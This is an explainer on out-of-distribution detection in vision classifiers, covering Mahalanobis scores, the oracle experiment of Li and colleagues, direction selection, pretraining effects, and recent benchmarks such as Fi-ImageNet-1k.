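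A ResNet-18 trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) was 95% accurate on those classes. When it was tested on images of dogs, however, the Mahalanobis score distinguished them from familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. Training had not required the network to tell the two animals apart, so its features gave the detector little information for doing so.

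The dogs are ordinary photographs that no attacker has altered, so making the network robust to small changes wouldn't help. Training it to distinguish cats from dogs probably would, but an attacker could still search for altered images that the new features miss. Li and colleagues' argument is about what the features represent, whereas Tramèr considers an attacker who can pick the worst image within a given distance, whatever the detector measures.

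### The oracle experiment

Li and colleagues' main experiment used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with three collections of OOD images. For each pairing of model and collection, they trained a linear classifier, called an oracle, to separate the features of familiar images from those of OOD images. A real detector doesn't have labelled OOD images, so they took the oracle's AUROC on held-out images as the best any feature-based detector could achieve.

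They also measured how much irrelevant features worsen detection with the Mahalanobis score. They found the main directions of variation in the familiar and OOD features together, then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best detection. If the ordinary score has an AUROC of 78%, the score with selected directions 90%, and the oracle 95%, then 12 points of the error come from irrelevant features, 5 from features that the oracle can't separate, and the remaining 5 from other causes.

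Selecting directions raised the real AUROCs by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. But the right directions depended on the OOD collection. With the smaller transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new object classes, made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals.

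A one-dimensional example shows why a good description of the normal data isn't enough. Suppose normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a variance of 1. Scoring each input by its distance from the normal mean gives an AUROC of about 86%. Scoring by distance from a point far to the left gives 92%, because inputs farther to the right then always count as more abnormal. If the OOD inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the second score's AUROC would fall to 8%, so choosing it safely requires knowing where the OOD inputs lie.

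The oracle's error may be reducible, although Li and colleagues called it irreducible. The oracle is linear, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores can produce curved boundaries. It also uses only the last hidden layer, and earlier layers may contain information that the last one discards. The full Mahalanobis detector of 2018 used several layers for this reason. The gain from selecting directions is more convincing evidence, because it shows that the ordinary score failed to use useful information that was available.

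### More varied training and other replies

One remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

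Some detectors, such as those using dropout, try to measure uncertainty about the network's parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as the network trains on more normal data, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In one test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made OOD detection worse.

Larger networks trained on more varied images can detect more out-of-distribution inputs, because they learn features that a narrow classifier doesn't need. With the largest logit as the score and a 5% false-alarm rate, a ResNet-50 detected 20% of the ImageNet-OOD images, while DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled internet images, detected 55%. DINOv2's oracle error was only a little over 5%, so its features contained most of the information needed. Li and colleagues conceded that extensive pre-training generally helps, but pointed out that some pretrained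 models had already seen the supposedly new classes, which makes the test easier.

Better scores can also help without any OOD examples. Müller and Hein, for example, made the Mahalanobis score more consistent across models just by normalising the features. But detectors still miss some of the information in the features. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured this gap in scanned-document classifiers, using 77 numbers that describe how a network responds when some of its parts are switched off. When one document class at a time was left out of training, a linear probe with access to OOD labels detected the missing class with an AUROC of 96% to 99%. A Mahalanobis score fitted to the same numbers, using only normal documents, reached 82% to 91%.

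Some apparent failures come from faulty tests. Balachandran first measured an AUROC of 32.6% with memos as the OOD class, but the network had trained on memos and the detector's normal data included them. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector reached 91.1%.

Even very large models struggle when the new classes closely resemble the old ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a barb (a freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors on eight supervised models. The best combination, DINOv3-7B with a normalised version of the relative Mahalanobis distance, caught only 35.6% of the images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Scores based on the Mahalanobis distance were still the best choice for six of the eight models.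 These images are unusually hard because people had already mistaken every one of them for a familiar class. With EVA02-L, another large model, the best detector's miss rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier collection of new classes.
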